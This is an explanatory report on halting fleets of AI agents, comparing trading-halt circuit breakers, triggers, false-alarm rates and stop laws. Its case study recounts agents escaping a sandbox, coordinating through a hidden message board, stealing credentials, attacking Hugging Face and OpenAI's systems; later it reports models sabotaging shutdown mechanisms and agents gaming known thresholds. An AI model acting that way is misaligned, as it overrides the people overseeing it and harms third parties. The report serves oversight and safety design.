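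Stock exchanges can halt trading with little delay because they set the threshold for a halt in advance. The worst delays in March 2020 came from out-of-date index prices and a manual stop in the futures market, and they lasted only minutes.

A halt may also miss some copies. If 5% of the 10,000 copies keep running for the rest of the day, they send about 71,500 more wrong payments, about seven times as many as the whole fleet sent in the first ten minutes. Cutting the delay from ten minutes to five would prevent fewer than 5,000 wrong payments, while halting half of the missed copies would prevent almost 36,000.

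Delaying a pause does more harm when the harm compounds, for example because agents pass faulty instructions to one another. The table shows total harm as a multiple of the harm in the first 15 minutes.

| Halt after | Constant rate | Rate doubles every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| 45 minutes | 3 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 15 |
| 2 hours | 8 | 255 |

In a real fleet, the doubling couldn't last long, because the problem stops spreading once it has affected every copy. But while the doubling continues, stopping the fleet after an hour instead of 15 minutes multiplies the total harm by 15.

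A company can also limit the harm by capping h. If each copy may send only three payments a day without a person's approval, the fleet can send at most 30,000 unapproved payments daily, even if nobody notices the fault. The European rule that disables a trading system after a set number of executions works the same way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet connection, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

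The two main accounts of what happened, both published on 26 August, are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote the latter with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the evidence and warned that these agents were often unreliable, so the report's counts are approximate.

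OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. While looking for other ways to pass, some agents found they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents expected Hugging Face's systems to hold answers to their tasks or clues about the scoring.

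On 10 July an agent found 14 access tokens for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. At 4:38 the next morning (all times are UTC), another uploaded file caused one of Hugging Face's servers to expose its passwords and keys. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a production server. According to OpenAI, the agents then gained administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

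The attack spread through the message board. METR found that about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one confirmed the file trick, and more than 90% soon afterwards. If the rise took until the first command at 16:07, participation doubled about every five hours, and it may have grown faster. This kind of spread makes an early pause especially valuable, because stopping the first agents would also have kept their discoveries from reaching the others.

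### What an earlier stop would have prevented

Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives daily counts for 9 to 13 July. We can use those counts to calculate how many actions would have remained if every agent had stopped at midnight.

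| All agents stop at the start of | Recorded actions prevented | What agents had already done |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | 13,834 (79%) | Reached the internet and taken over another organisation's test application |
| 11 July | 12,699 (72%) | Found working Hugging Face access tokens |
| 12 July | 5,022 (29%) | Run commands on production servers and gained administrator access |
| 13 July | 1,130 (6%) | Copied private data and joined Hugging Face's internal network |

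A day's delay from 11 July to 12 July would have made the largest difference, but the number of actions is a poor measure of damage. On 11 July, the busiest day, Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions. For 700 agents, that is about one action each every two hours, much slower than in the payments example. Yet one stolen credential gave administrator access across several groups of servers that evening, because Hugging Face had once set up its permissions wrongly. Most of the other actions did far less harm, and many probably achieved nothing.

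To estimate harm in a case like this, h would have to measure damage per hour instead of actions per hour. Nobody could have known the damage per hour in advance, because it depended on which weaknesses the agents found.

### Where the time went

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

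The agents carried on until their traffic knocked out Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it without the old messages and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight that night, agents were back on the public internet.

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face detected it and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about 58 hours after its server first leaked secrets. According to noze, Hugging Face's security tools had produced warnings earlier but did not combine them or rate them as serious enough. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

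At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, which led staff to begin stopping the agents' ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack.

| Part of the delay | Length | Could an automatic halt have shortened it? |
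|---|---|---|
| Decision after the alert of 27 June | 8 days until Artifactory went offline | Yes, if the alert had been a trigger |
| Detection after the first leak on 11 July | 8 days and 7 hours until the next relevant alert | Only if OpenAI had a monitor that recognised the attack |
| Decision after the alert of 19 July | 5 hours and 34 minutes until the first stops | Yes, by several hours |
| Transmission after the first stops | Into 20 July, when OpenAI had blocked all new runs | Partly, with one command that stopped every run |

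Detection took about 97% of the time between the first leak and the first stop. An automatic halt triggered by the 19 July alert would have removed most of the remaining 3%, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion six days earlier.

A halt within an hour of the alert would have helped OpenAI by preventing three later events. At 14:43 on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. But OpenAI connected the alert with ExploitGym only later, so an automatic rule would have needed a faster way to identify the responsible agents, or would have had to stop many others too.

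OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It claims the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Together, these changes might have prevented the whole intrusion. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

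OpenAI's claim about the monitor calls for some caution, because the company made it after studying what the agents had done and does not say how often the monitor raises false alarms. METR did not assess the company's safeguards or its planned changes. The 30-minute rule is a more convincing response to what went wrong on 27 June, because staff already knew the activity was real and would have been expected to pause it under the new rule.

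### An unplanned partial halt

At about 1:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them, since the agents had not mentioned any shared deadline.

Hugging Face recorded about half as many actions on 12 July as on the day before. Part of the drop may instead have happened because the agents had found little that would help them trick the scorer.

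The agents that kept running still did serious damage. That afternoon they collected more credentials from servers in four cloud regions, and before midnight they set up a connection to Hugging Face's internal network from a compromised server. At 0:50 on 13 July they downloaded its private source code. They did not have to start over after losing the coordinators, because they could use passwords and methods that other agents had already shared.

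The earlier example assumed that the 5% of copies a halt couldn't reach would do exactly 5% of the fleet's usual harm. In a fleet that shares information, those copies may do more than that, so a halt that reached the other 95% could prevent much less than 95% of the harm still to come.

### Harm that a pause cannot stop

N × h × D is an upper limit on harm only if no single action does more damage than the estimate allows, the rate stays at or below h, the halt reaches every copy, and the effects end when the agents stop.

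Some harm is done within minutes. On 11 July an agent uploaded its malicious file at 4:35, and Hugging Face's server leaked the secrets at 4:38. They were on the message board by 5:04. Even if the upload had set off an alert, staff who took the full 30 minutes to decide would have been too late. Only a check before the upload could have prevented the leak, like the checks that brokers must run on orders before they reach an exchange.

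Agents can also set up programs and tasks on other systems, and these can remain after the agents stop. One agent installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had stopped every agent, no new commands would have arrived, but the program would have stayed on the servers until Hugging Face removed it. Other agents left small programs that would report how the scoring worked after the agents' own runs had ended. An ordinary business agent can do the same by scheduling a hundred payments for next week.

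Damage may not appear until later. On 9 July agents planted an altered copy of a trusted software package in Artifactory, where any system that requested the package could have run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. But on 19 July agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used it to regain administrator access.

A problem can also outlast a pause because of what the model learned in training. OpenAI erased the first message board when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, but agents set up another two days later. Their model had gone through training while the first board was active, and OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels.

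Stolen passwords keep working after a pause until somebody revokes them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced credentials, rebuilt affected machines and closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 Artifactory repositories they had used for messages. A faster pause would have reduced this cleanup but not eliminated it.

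### Why a halted trade is different

During a trading halt, sellers' programs can keep running and sending orders, but the exchange does not execute them. The exchange doesn't need to find the program at fault, because it controls the place where every order takes effect. A halt does not undo earlier trades. Exchanges can cancel some of them afterwards, as they did after the flash crash of 2010, but nobody can reverse an AI agent's disclosure of a password.

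Hugging Face's response was closer to a trading halt than OpenAI's was. It cut off access on 13 July, which stopped the agents' actions where they took effect, three days before it said publicly that it still did not know which model was behind them. But the cutoff protected only Hugging Face, and agents attacked OpenAI's own systems six days later.

An operator could copy this advantage by closing the routes through which its agents act, such as a payment service or the connection from a sandbox to the internet. This could stop a faulty fleet even if some agents kept running. The route would have to be secure, though. OpenAI had installed Artifactory to give agents software packages without direct internet access, but the agents found a flaw in it and used the flaw to reach the internet.

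## What signal would trip a halt of AI agents

An exchange can decide whether to halt trading by checking one number, the S&P 500. The index is public and updates every second, and a fall in it is more or less the harm that the halt is meant to slow. A company that runs ten thousand copies of an AI agent has no comparable number. It can count actions, errors, messages, spending or complaints, but some of these may look normal while the agents do serious damage.

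The most direct measures of harm usually arrive late. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent pay invoices into the wrong accounts. The company can count payments within seconds, but the count doesn't change, because each wrong payment replaces a right one, and the bank reports every transfer as successful. The company finds out about the error two weeks later, when suppliers ask where their money is.

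The right measure also depends on the agents' work. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) argues that a systemic risk, which threatens a whole system, always depends on a particular domain. Wang and Saxena list different warning signs for different professions: abnormal patterns of medical orders in a hospital, contradictory filings in a law firm, and unusual changes to permissions in software development. They also point out that security tests for agents record whether an attack succeeded, but that the field has no measures of harm to other people. One measure they suggest is the number of later decisions that relied on a corrupted record.

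Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat circuit breakers for AI agents as a problem of control under partial observation. The operator has to decide when to stop the agents, based on signals that show only part of what is going on. This description also fits most fleets outside finance.

### Signals that researchers have proposed

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a marketplace, largely sealed off from the open internet, where AI agents hire and trade with one another. Its circuit breakers would trip when transactions between agents rise rapidly, when one group of agents takes an unusual share of resources, or when new tools appear in the network at a high rate.

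The response would come in tiers. The mildest would raise fees or limit requests for the fastest agents, or for one part of the marketplace. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity. Tiers make a poor signal more useful, because a false alarm that slows a few agents for ten minutes does much less harm than one that stops them all. Tomašev and colleagues do not suggest numbers for the thresholds.

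Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, also propose measuring how strongly agents' actions correlate, then slowing or pausing the agents when the correlation gets too high. Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared the report for the Australian government. In one of the report's examples, households use AI agents to choose an energy supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a large share of the agents switch to it at once. The surge in demand makes the supplier raise its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which then raises its own. The problem is visible only in the agents' combined actions, because each agent does its job correctly.

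They would use a similar trigger for shared resources, such as the water in a reservoir or a daily allowance of computing requests. The amount left is the closest equivalent to a share index, because every agent's use changes it and running out is itself the harm.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that agents might act alike without communicating because similar models trained on overlapping data may converge on the same strategy. It overstates the contrast with people when it calls their correlated behaviour always intentional, since the portfolio insurers of 1987 sold together without any agreement. If agents can converge in this way, a monitor that only reads their messages to each other will miss it.

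Each of these signals would catch some failures and miss others:

| Signal | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of transactions | Floods of requests and runaway loops | Wrong actions at a normal pace |
| Share of resources held by one group | One group crowding out the rest | Small harms spread evenly across a fleet |
| Rate of new tools | Agents quickly gaining new abilities | Misuse of tools they already have |
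| Correlation of actions | Many copies making the same mistake | Copies doing damage in different ways |
| Level of a shared resource | Overuse | Harm that uses none of it, such as leaked data |

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why the choice of signal matters. A frequency trigger might have stopped OpenAI's agents on 4 July, when their traffic knocked out the company's package store. It would have been less useful during the attack, when each agent acted only occasionally. A correlation trigger looks more promising, because most of the agents on the message board soon joined in, but it would have had to detect that they were attacking the same outside company. Similar behaviour alone was normal, because OpenAI had told all these agents to attack software.

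A single outside connection was a simpler signal that something was wrong, because the agents' sandbox was supposed to have no internet access. A trigger like this needs no estimate of normal variation, but it works only for things the designers thought to forbid. An alert alone also does not stop the agents, as OpenAI's earlier warnings showed.

When agents pass harmful instructions to one another, the speed of the spread may give an earlier warning than the damage so far. Wang and Saxena measure it with the reproduction number from epidemiology, which here is the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. If k agents read a message and each has a probability p of obeying it and passing it on, the number is k × p. In tests that Wang and Saxena cite, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 10.7% of the time, which they use as an upper estimate of p. With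 p at that value, a message with ten readers has a reproduction number of 1.07, so the spread can sustain itself. In the example of the 1987 selling programs, g had the same role, since each round of selling was at least as large as the last once g reached 1.

A reproduction number above 1 would be a good reason to halt a fleet while few agents are compromised. But to measure it, the operator has to know which agents are compromised, and an operator who knew that could stop those agents instead of the whole fleet.

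Signals that cover a whole population also require data from all of it. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can see its own agents but not the wider pattern they belong to. A shared marketplace could collect the data from all its participants. On the open internet, agents don't interact through a common platform, so nobody can calculate the correlation.

### How often a trigger would misfire

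A trigger that checks a fleet once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the trigger causes about five false halts a year. That may be acceptable for one signal, but a company watching twenty signals with the same error rate would have about 105 false halts a year. Checking one signal every second would produce about 315 false alarms a year, although many would come in clusters, and one halt could cover a whole cluster.

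Whether five false halts a year are too many depends on what they cost. Suppose two real faults occur each year and the trigger catches both, so two of the seven halts are justified. If each halt costs $100,000 in delayed work and each justified one prevents $2 million of damage, the company spends $700,000 to save $4 million. If each halt costs $1 million, perhaps because customers cannot do without the agents, the company loses a net $3 million a year with the same trigger.

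Waiting until the signal has lasted for some time prevents false halts caused by momentary glitches, but it delays every justified halt. The Korea Exchange, for example, requires a fall to last a minute before it halts trading.

A trigger's error rate depends on how much the fleet's behaviour varies when nothing is wrong. If each of 10,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of making an error in any minute, the fleet averages ten errors a minute. If the errors are independent, their standard deviation, a measure of how far the count typically strays from the average, is about 3. A threshold of 27 errors a minute would trip by chance less than once in 100,000 minutes.

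Copies of one model are unlikely to make errors independently. For N agents with an error probability of p and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

This gives about 3 when ρ is zero and about 32 when ρ is 0.01. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between any two agents, but 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs.

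Ordinary events can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose that in 999 minutes out of 1,000, about 0.09% of agents make an error. In the remaining minute, a website that many of them use stops responding, and 10% of the agents fail together. The average is still ten errors a minute, and the correlation is about 0.01. A threshold of 27 would stop this fleet more than 500 times a year, compared with about three times if the agents failed independently.

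The operator could raise the threshold to about 1,100 errors so that the website's outages no longer trip it, but the trigger would then miss a real fault that made 500 agents misbehave every minute. A fleet is dangerous because its agents tend to fail together, and this tendency also makes a dangerous failure harder to tell from a harmless one.

A larger fleet does not solve this problem. With a million agents and the same error rate, the average is 1,000 errors a minute. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 32. At a correlation of 0.01, it is about 3,200, still more than three times the average. Nagaraj and Lee find something similar in their mathematical model, where shocks common to all agents keep systemic risk from falling below a certain level.

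Nobody has a reliable figure for how strongly working agents' errors correlate. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.7 if every pair was equally correlated. They also cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. These figures may not carry over to failures at work, because the studies measured forecasts and test answers, but they suggest that a correlation of 0.01 is not an extreme assumption.

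An operator could filter out some of the variation that all copies share by comparing them with one another. If only half the fleet has received an update, a website outage should affect both halves, but a faulty update should affect only one. A trigger based on the difference between the halves would not trip during most outages, but it also would not trip if a malicious web page misled every copy equally.

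### A simulated market with a public price

Trading agents do have a shared number to watch, the market price, which everyone can read. Wang and Saxena tested several controls, some of them based on price, in a simulated market. Their study is a preprint and covers a single stock, but it is unusually direct evidence on how the choice of trigger affects a fleet.

They began by measuring how three language models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, make trading decisions. Each model received each of 108 market descriptions three times and had to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions varied the stock, its recent price change, and whether the investor's 300 shares had already lost 3%. Half included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

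After this fake headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, almost always the whole position. Without a headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if the shares were already losing money, while Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold at a loss.

All three models also sold every time they read a fake press release that had misled real investors in 2000. When shown a hacked news agency's false tweet from 2013, Gemini sold in 28% of cases if the tweet named Barack Obama and in 96% if it said "the President" instead. When the tweet named Obama, most of the replies in which Gemini didn't sell identified the hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini apparently remembered the incident rather than judging the claim, so testing an agent with well-known hoaxes could make it look safer than it is.

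Wang and Saxena then simulated up to 800 agents that traded with the measured probabilities. The stock had a constant true value of $100, and the simulation ran for an hour. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published agent design takes to make one. Other traders, who knew the true value, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below it.

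Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks began:

- A fake headline appeared. By itself it lowered the price by 0.1%.
- A program sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which by itself lowered the price by 2.6%.
- A program sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, which by itself lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash.

With 400 agents, the fake headline produced an average fall of about 9.6%. Those agents held 120,000 shares in total, as many as the smaller program sold. The smaller program sold 200 shares a second, which the value-based buyers could absorb once the price was $2.50 too low, but the agents sold nearly 500 a second for about four minutes. At that rate, the price would have had to fall about $6 to attract enough buyers even if the sales had been spread evenly, and they actually arrived in blocks of 300 shares. When Wang and Saxena had each agent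 split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%), but 400 still caused one every time.

As with portfolio insurance, the number of participants made a large difference. A headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300.

The table shows the average of the deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents under each control, except in the first row.

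| Control | Fake headline | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit up-limit down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Rule-based freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Limit up-limit down did not pause trading in any of the 300 headline runs because the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price as the agents' orders arrived over four minutes. During the larger sale, it paused trading twice per run, but the agents still made the fall deeper.

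The freeze worked much better. Its advantages were that it acted without waiting for a language model to respond and had a much tighter trigger. It is a fixed rule that blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price falls within a minute by more than three times its normal one-minute standard deviation. Random noise moved the simulated price by about one cent a second, so the threshold is at most about 23 cents (1 cent × √60 × 3), or roughly 0.2% of the price. Limit up-limit down, by comparison, lets the price move 5% from its average.

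A tight trigger also misfires more often. In an hour without any shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. With ten-minute freezes, the Gemini agents would have spent about 24 minutes of every hour frozen. One agent's sale of 300 shares moves the price by about 12 cents in a calm market, so two such sales close together can start a freeze.

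Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. Combined with the loss limits, the higher threshold still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents. But even 0.2 an hour is more than one false freeze in a normal trading day. Real share prices also jump more often than the simulation's random noise, so freezes would probably be more frequent in a real market. The false freezes might still be tolerable, because they stop only the agents' orders.

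Requiring a second source stopped the agents from acting on the fake headline but didn't help with the two large sales, because the agents were then reacting to prices. This check also depends on the sources being independent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, as it might if one news outlet copied another, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs.

The loss limits stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. They were less effective against the headline, because the agents sold before any of them had lost that much. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which used the same 3% threshold but sold the agent's shares instead of stopping it from trading. With the stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds. The freeze could not prevent this, since stop-loss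 orders bypassed it.

Real agents would probably not all work on a four-minute cycle. Giving each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes raised the number needed for a crash. With these varied cycles, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Faster agents were more dangerous. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall after the larger sale deepened to 35.9%.

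A price trigger responds to a drop whether a hoax or real news caused it, so Wang and Saxena also tested a genuine 8% drop in the stock's value. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% to 11% below the stock's new value. With the freeze and the loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of that value. In this market, stopping the agents after true news kept their investors from selling too cheaply, rather than trapping them in a falling stock.

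This result depends on buyers who always know what the stock is worth and never run out of money or become too afraid to buy. A ten-minute freeze gives them time to restore the price, so it is almost bound to help. In May 2010, many of the firms that normally bought had paused or left. Wang and Saxena found that the freeze and loss limits still worked with half as many of these buyers, but they did not test a market in which the buyers leave.

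The number of agents needed for a crash also applies only to a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the accounts that Robinhood, a US broker, reported customers had opened for trading by AI agents, but all 1,500 would have to trade the same stock using the same model's decisions. Other results depend on a small sample, since each trading probability comes from nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The headline result is firmer because, in a separate check where Luna made each decision live, 200 agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs, the same as with the measured probabilities.

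Every broker can read the same price, so separate freezes would start at nearly the same time without coordination. Purchasing or coding agents have no shared number like this. Somebody would have to choose one, calculate it from many companies' data, and publish it quickly enough to trigger the stops in time.

### Whether agents should know the threshold

Researchers who propose circuit breakers for agents tend to want the thresholds hidden. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for instance by slowing a burst of transactions. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or programs aim at it. They propose hidden triggers that change over time, much as a financial auditor does not announce what he will check. Reid and colleagues likewise say that the trigger conditions for breakers that protect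 a shared resource "must be opaque to participants".

Keeping a halt threshold secret helps only against agents that adapt to it, not against those that malfunction. How much it helps depends on whether the threshold limits the harm itself or only a sign of it. For example, a rule might stop any agent that sends more than 100 messages an hour. If the rule is meant to prevent spam, it still works when an agent learns the limit and sends 99. But if the messages matter only because they may show that agents are coordinating an attack, an agent that sends 99 can continue the attack. There is therefore a good case for publishing limits on harm itself, while the case for secrecy is stronger when the limit is on a sign of harm.

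A hidden threshold is harder for outsiders to check. In the 1990s anyone could see that the exchanges' published thresholds had become outdated, and regulators urged the exchanges to raise them. If a company's secret threshold became outdated as its fleet grew, outsiders might not find out until the agents stopped for no reason or failed to stop when they should. Businesses that rely on the agents also need a rough idea of when a halt is likely so they can plan for it. Companies that join a shared marketplace may be reluctant to accept a rule that can stop their agents at a threshold they don't know.

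Agents might discover the threshold for a halt even if it is kept secret. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries, so if one had worked out what triggered a halt, the others could have learned it within hours. A threshold that never changes is likely to stay secret only until the first few halts.

A random threshold would avoid some of these problems. The operator could announce that the limit will be between 80 and 120 messages an hour, then draw the exact number at random every hour. Outsiders could still check whether the range was sensible, but an agent that sent 99 messages would be over the limit nearly half the time. Nobody could precisely time a last-minute rush, which should weaken any magnet effect. But a harmless agent with 85 messages to send would sometimes trip the limit too.

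## Who can stop every copy, and by what authority

A trigger is useful only if somebody can stop the agents when it trips. An exchange can halt trading in a stock because it matches the orders, and rules require US exchanges to halt together. AI agents' actions don't pass through a comparable central point. One company may run the model, another the program around it, and others the services the agent acts on. Each can stop only its own part, and most AI laws don't require any of them to have that ability.

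### Where an agent can be stopped

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes an AI model from the program that runs it. The model only produces output. If it writes a request to send an email, no email is sent until the program, which holds the password to the mail account, carries out the request.

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The company's program runs on a rented cloud server and sends each invoice to a model on the developer's servers. The model returns an instruction to pay, which the program passes to the bank with a digital key to the company's account. The developer can stop answering the program's requests, the cloud company can shut down the rented server, the paying company can close its program or cancel the key, and the bank can refuse the payment.

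The table extends this to a whole fleet. It draws on Perez's list of six places to stop an agent and adds separate rows for credentials and outside services.

| Point of control | Who controls it | What a stop there achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model servers | Developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | No new output for any agent that uses those servers | Instructions already issued; downloaded copies; agents that switch to another model |
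| Operator's program and its server | Operator or its cloud host | Stops one operator's agents | All other operators' agents; programs restarted elsewhere |
| Credentials | Operator, or the service that issued them | Closes the accounts the agent was using | Stolen credentials; accounts the agent has created |
| Services on which agents act | Bank, shop, software host and so on | Blocks actions there, whichever model the agent uses | Actions on every other service |
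| Processors and power | Chip maker, data centre or electricity company | Stops everything on that equipment | Agents on other equipment; work already sent out |

A developer can stop every copy of a model at once if no one else runs it. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it withdrew two models from all users after a US government order barred foreigners from using them. But stopping a model doesn't cancel the instructions it has already issued. If 10,000 programs each hold a queue of 20 approved payments, 200,000 payments can still go out after the model stops.

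Open-weight models are harder to stop because the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can run a copy on their own machines, outside the developer's control. A website that distributes the model can delete the file, but this prevents only new downloads. Among the forty documents he examined, Perez found no law or standard that addresses such websites.

Agents can also change models. Suppose 6,000 of a fleet's 10,000 agents use the developer's servers, 3,000 use cloud companies that host the same model, and 1,000 use downloaded copies. If the developer stops its servers, but a quarter of the 6,000 agents switch automatically to a rival's model when the first doesn't respond, only 4,500 agents stop.

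How much this matters depends on the fault. If the cause was a bad update to the developer's servers, the 1,500 that switched have escaped it, and the downloaded copies never received it. If a malicious web page misled the agents, the same page may also mislead the rival's model, and more than half the fleet keeps running.

A service such as a bank comes closest to an exchange, since it can block an action regardless of which model initiated it. But it may not be able to tell which of its customers are programs. Perez cites a proposal by Chan and colleagues to give agents separate channels, which a provider could close while leaving those for humans open. Korea's sidecar similarly stops only program trading.

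Other researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their licence. If the licence lapsed, agents on those processors would stop without anyone having to decide to stop them, but so would everything else running on them. The control would work only on processors built to include it.

### Keeping the stop out of the agent's hands

Telling an agent to stop when asked is not a reliable control. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was moved to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that rank above a user's messages.

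These situations were artificial. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios that Perez also cites, agents misbehaved to avoid shutdown in only about 16% of cases. But a control that failed that often would leave 1,600 of 10,000 copies running, so it makes sense to put the control where the agent cannot change it.

Agents may also obey the wrong person. In one case, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. Attackers would be tempted to misuse a command that can stop a whole fleet, so the system would have to check who sent it and whether that person had the authority.

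### The law in force

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The provider has to build the button, and the company using the system has to assign someone to oversee the system. No public authority can press the button. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

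This kind of button stops only one company's use of a system. Under Article 26, a company that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its use, then inform the provider and the authorities. If a thousand companies used the same faulty agent, each would have to reach that conclusion separately. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. These deadlines may suit an investigation, but they are far too long for harm that spreads in minutes.

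The Act can also give the duty to a company that is poorly placed to carry it out. A firm that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system becomes the legal provider, even though the original developer may still run the model. The developer must cooperate with the new provider, but Perez points out that this cooperation is mainly for proving that the system meets the Act's requirements, not for stopping it.

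Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power could affect many copies at once, but the Commission would have to decide to use it, and it covers whether the model is on the market rather than what its agents are doing at that moment.

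South Korea and Vietnam give public bodies a larger role. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because so many agencies share the power and none has an organisation to use it. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies order a suspension or recall.

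Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, the Vietnamese law, and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The Californian provision requires only that a developer revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee alters the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated.

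Governments can do more than the count of seven suggests, because Perez left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving. For example, California's vehicle regulator suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021. His list also doesn't cover every country. Still, none of the seven covers the processors or the power supply, and none provides for a halt at several points at once, which a fleet spread across companies would need.

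### The bills in Congress

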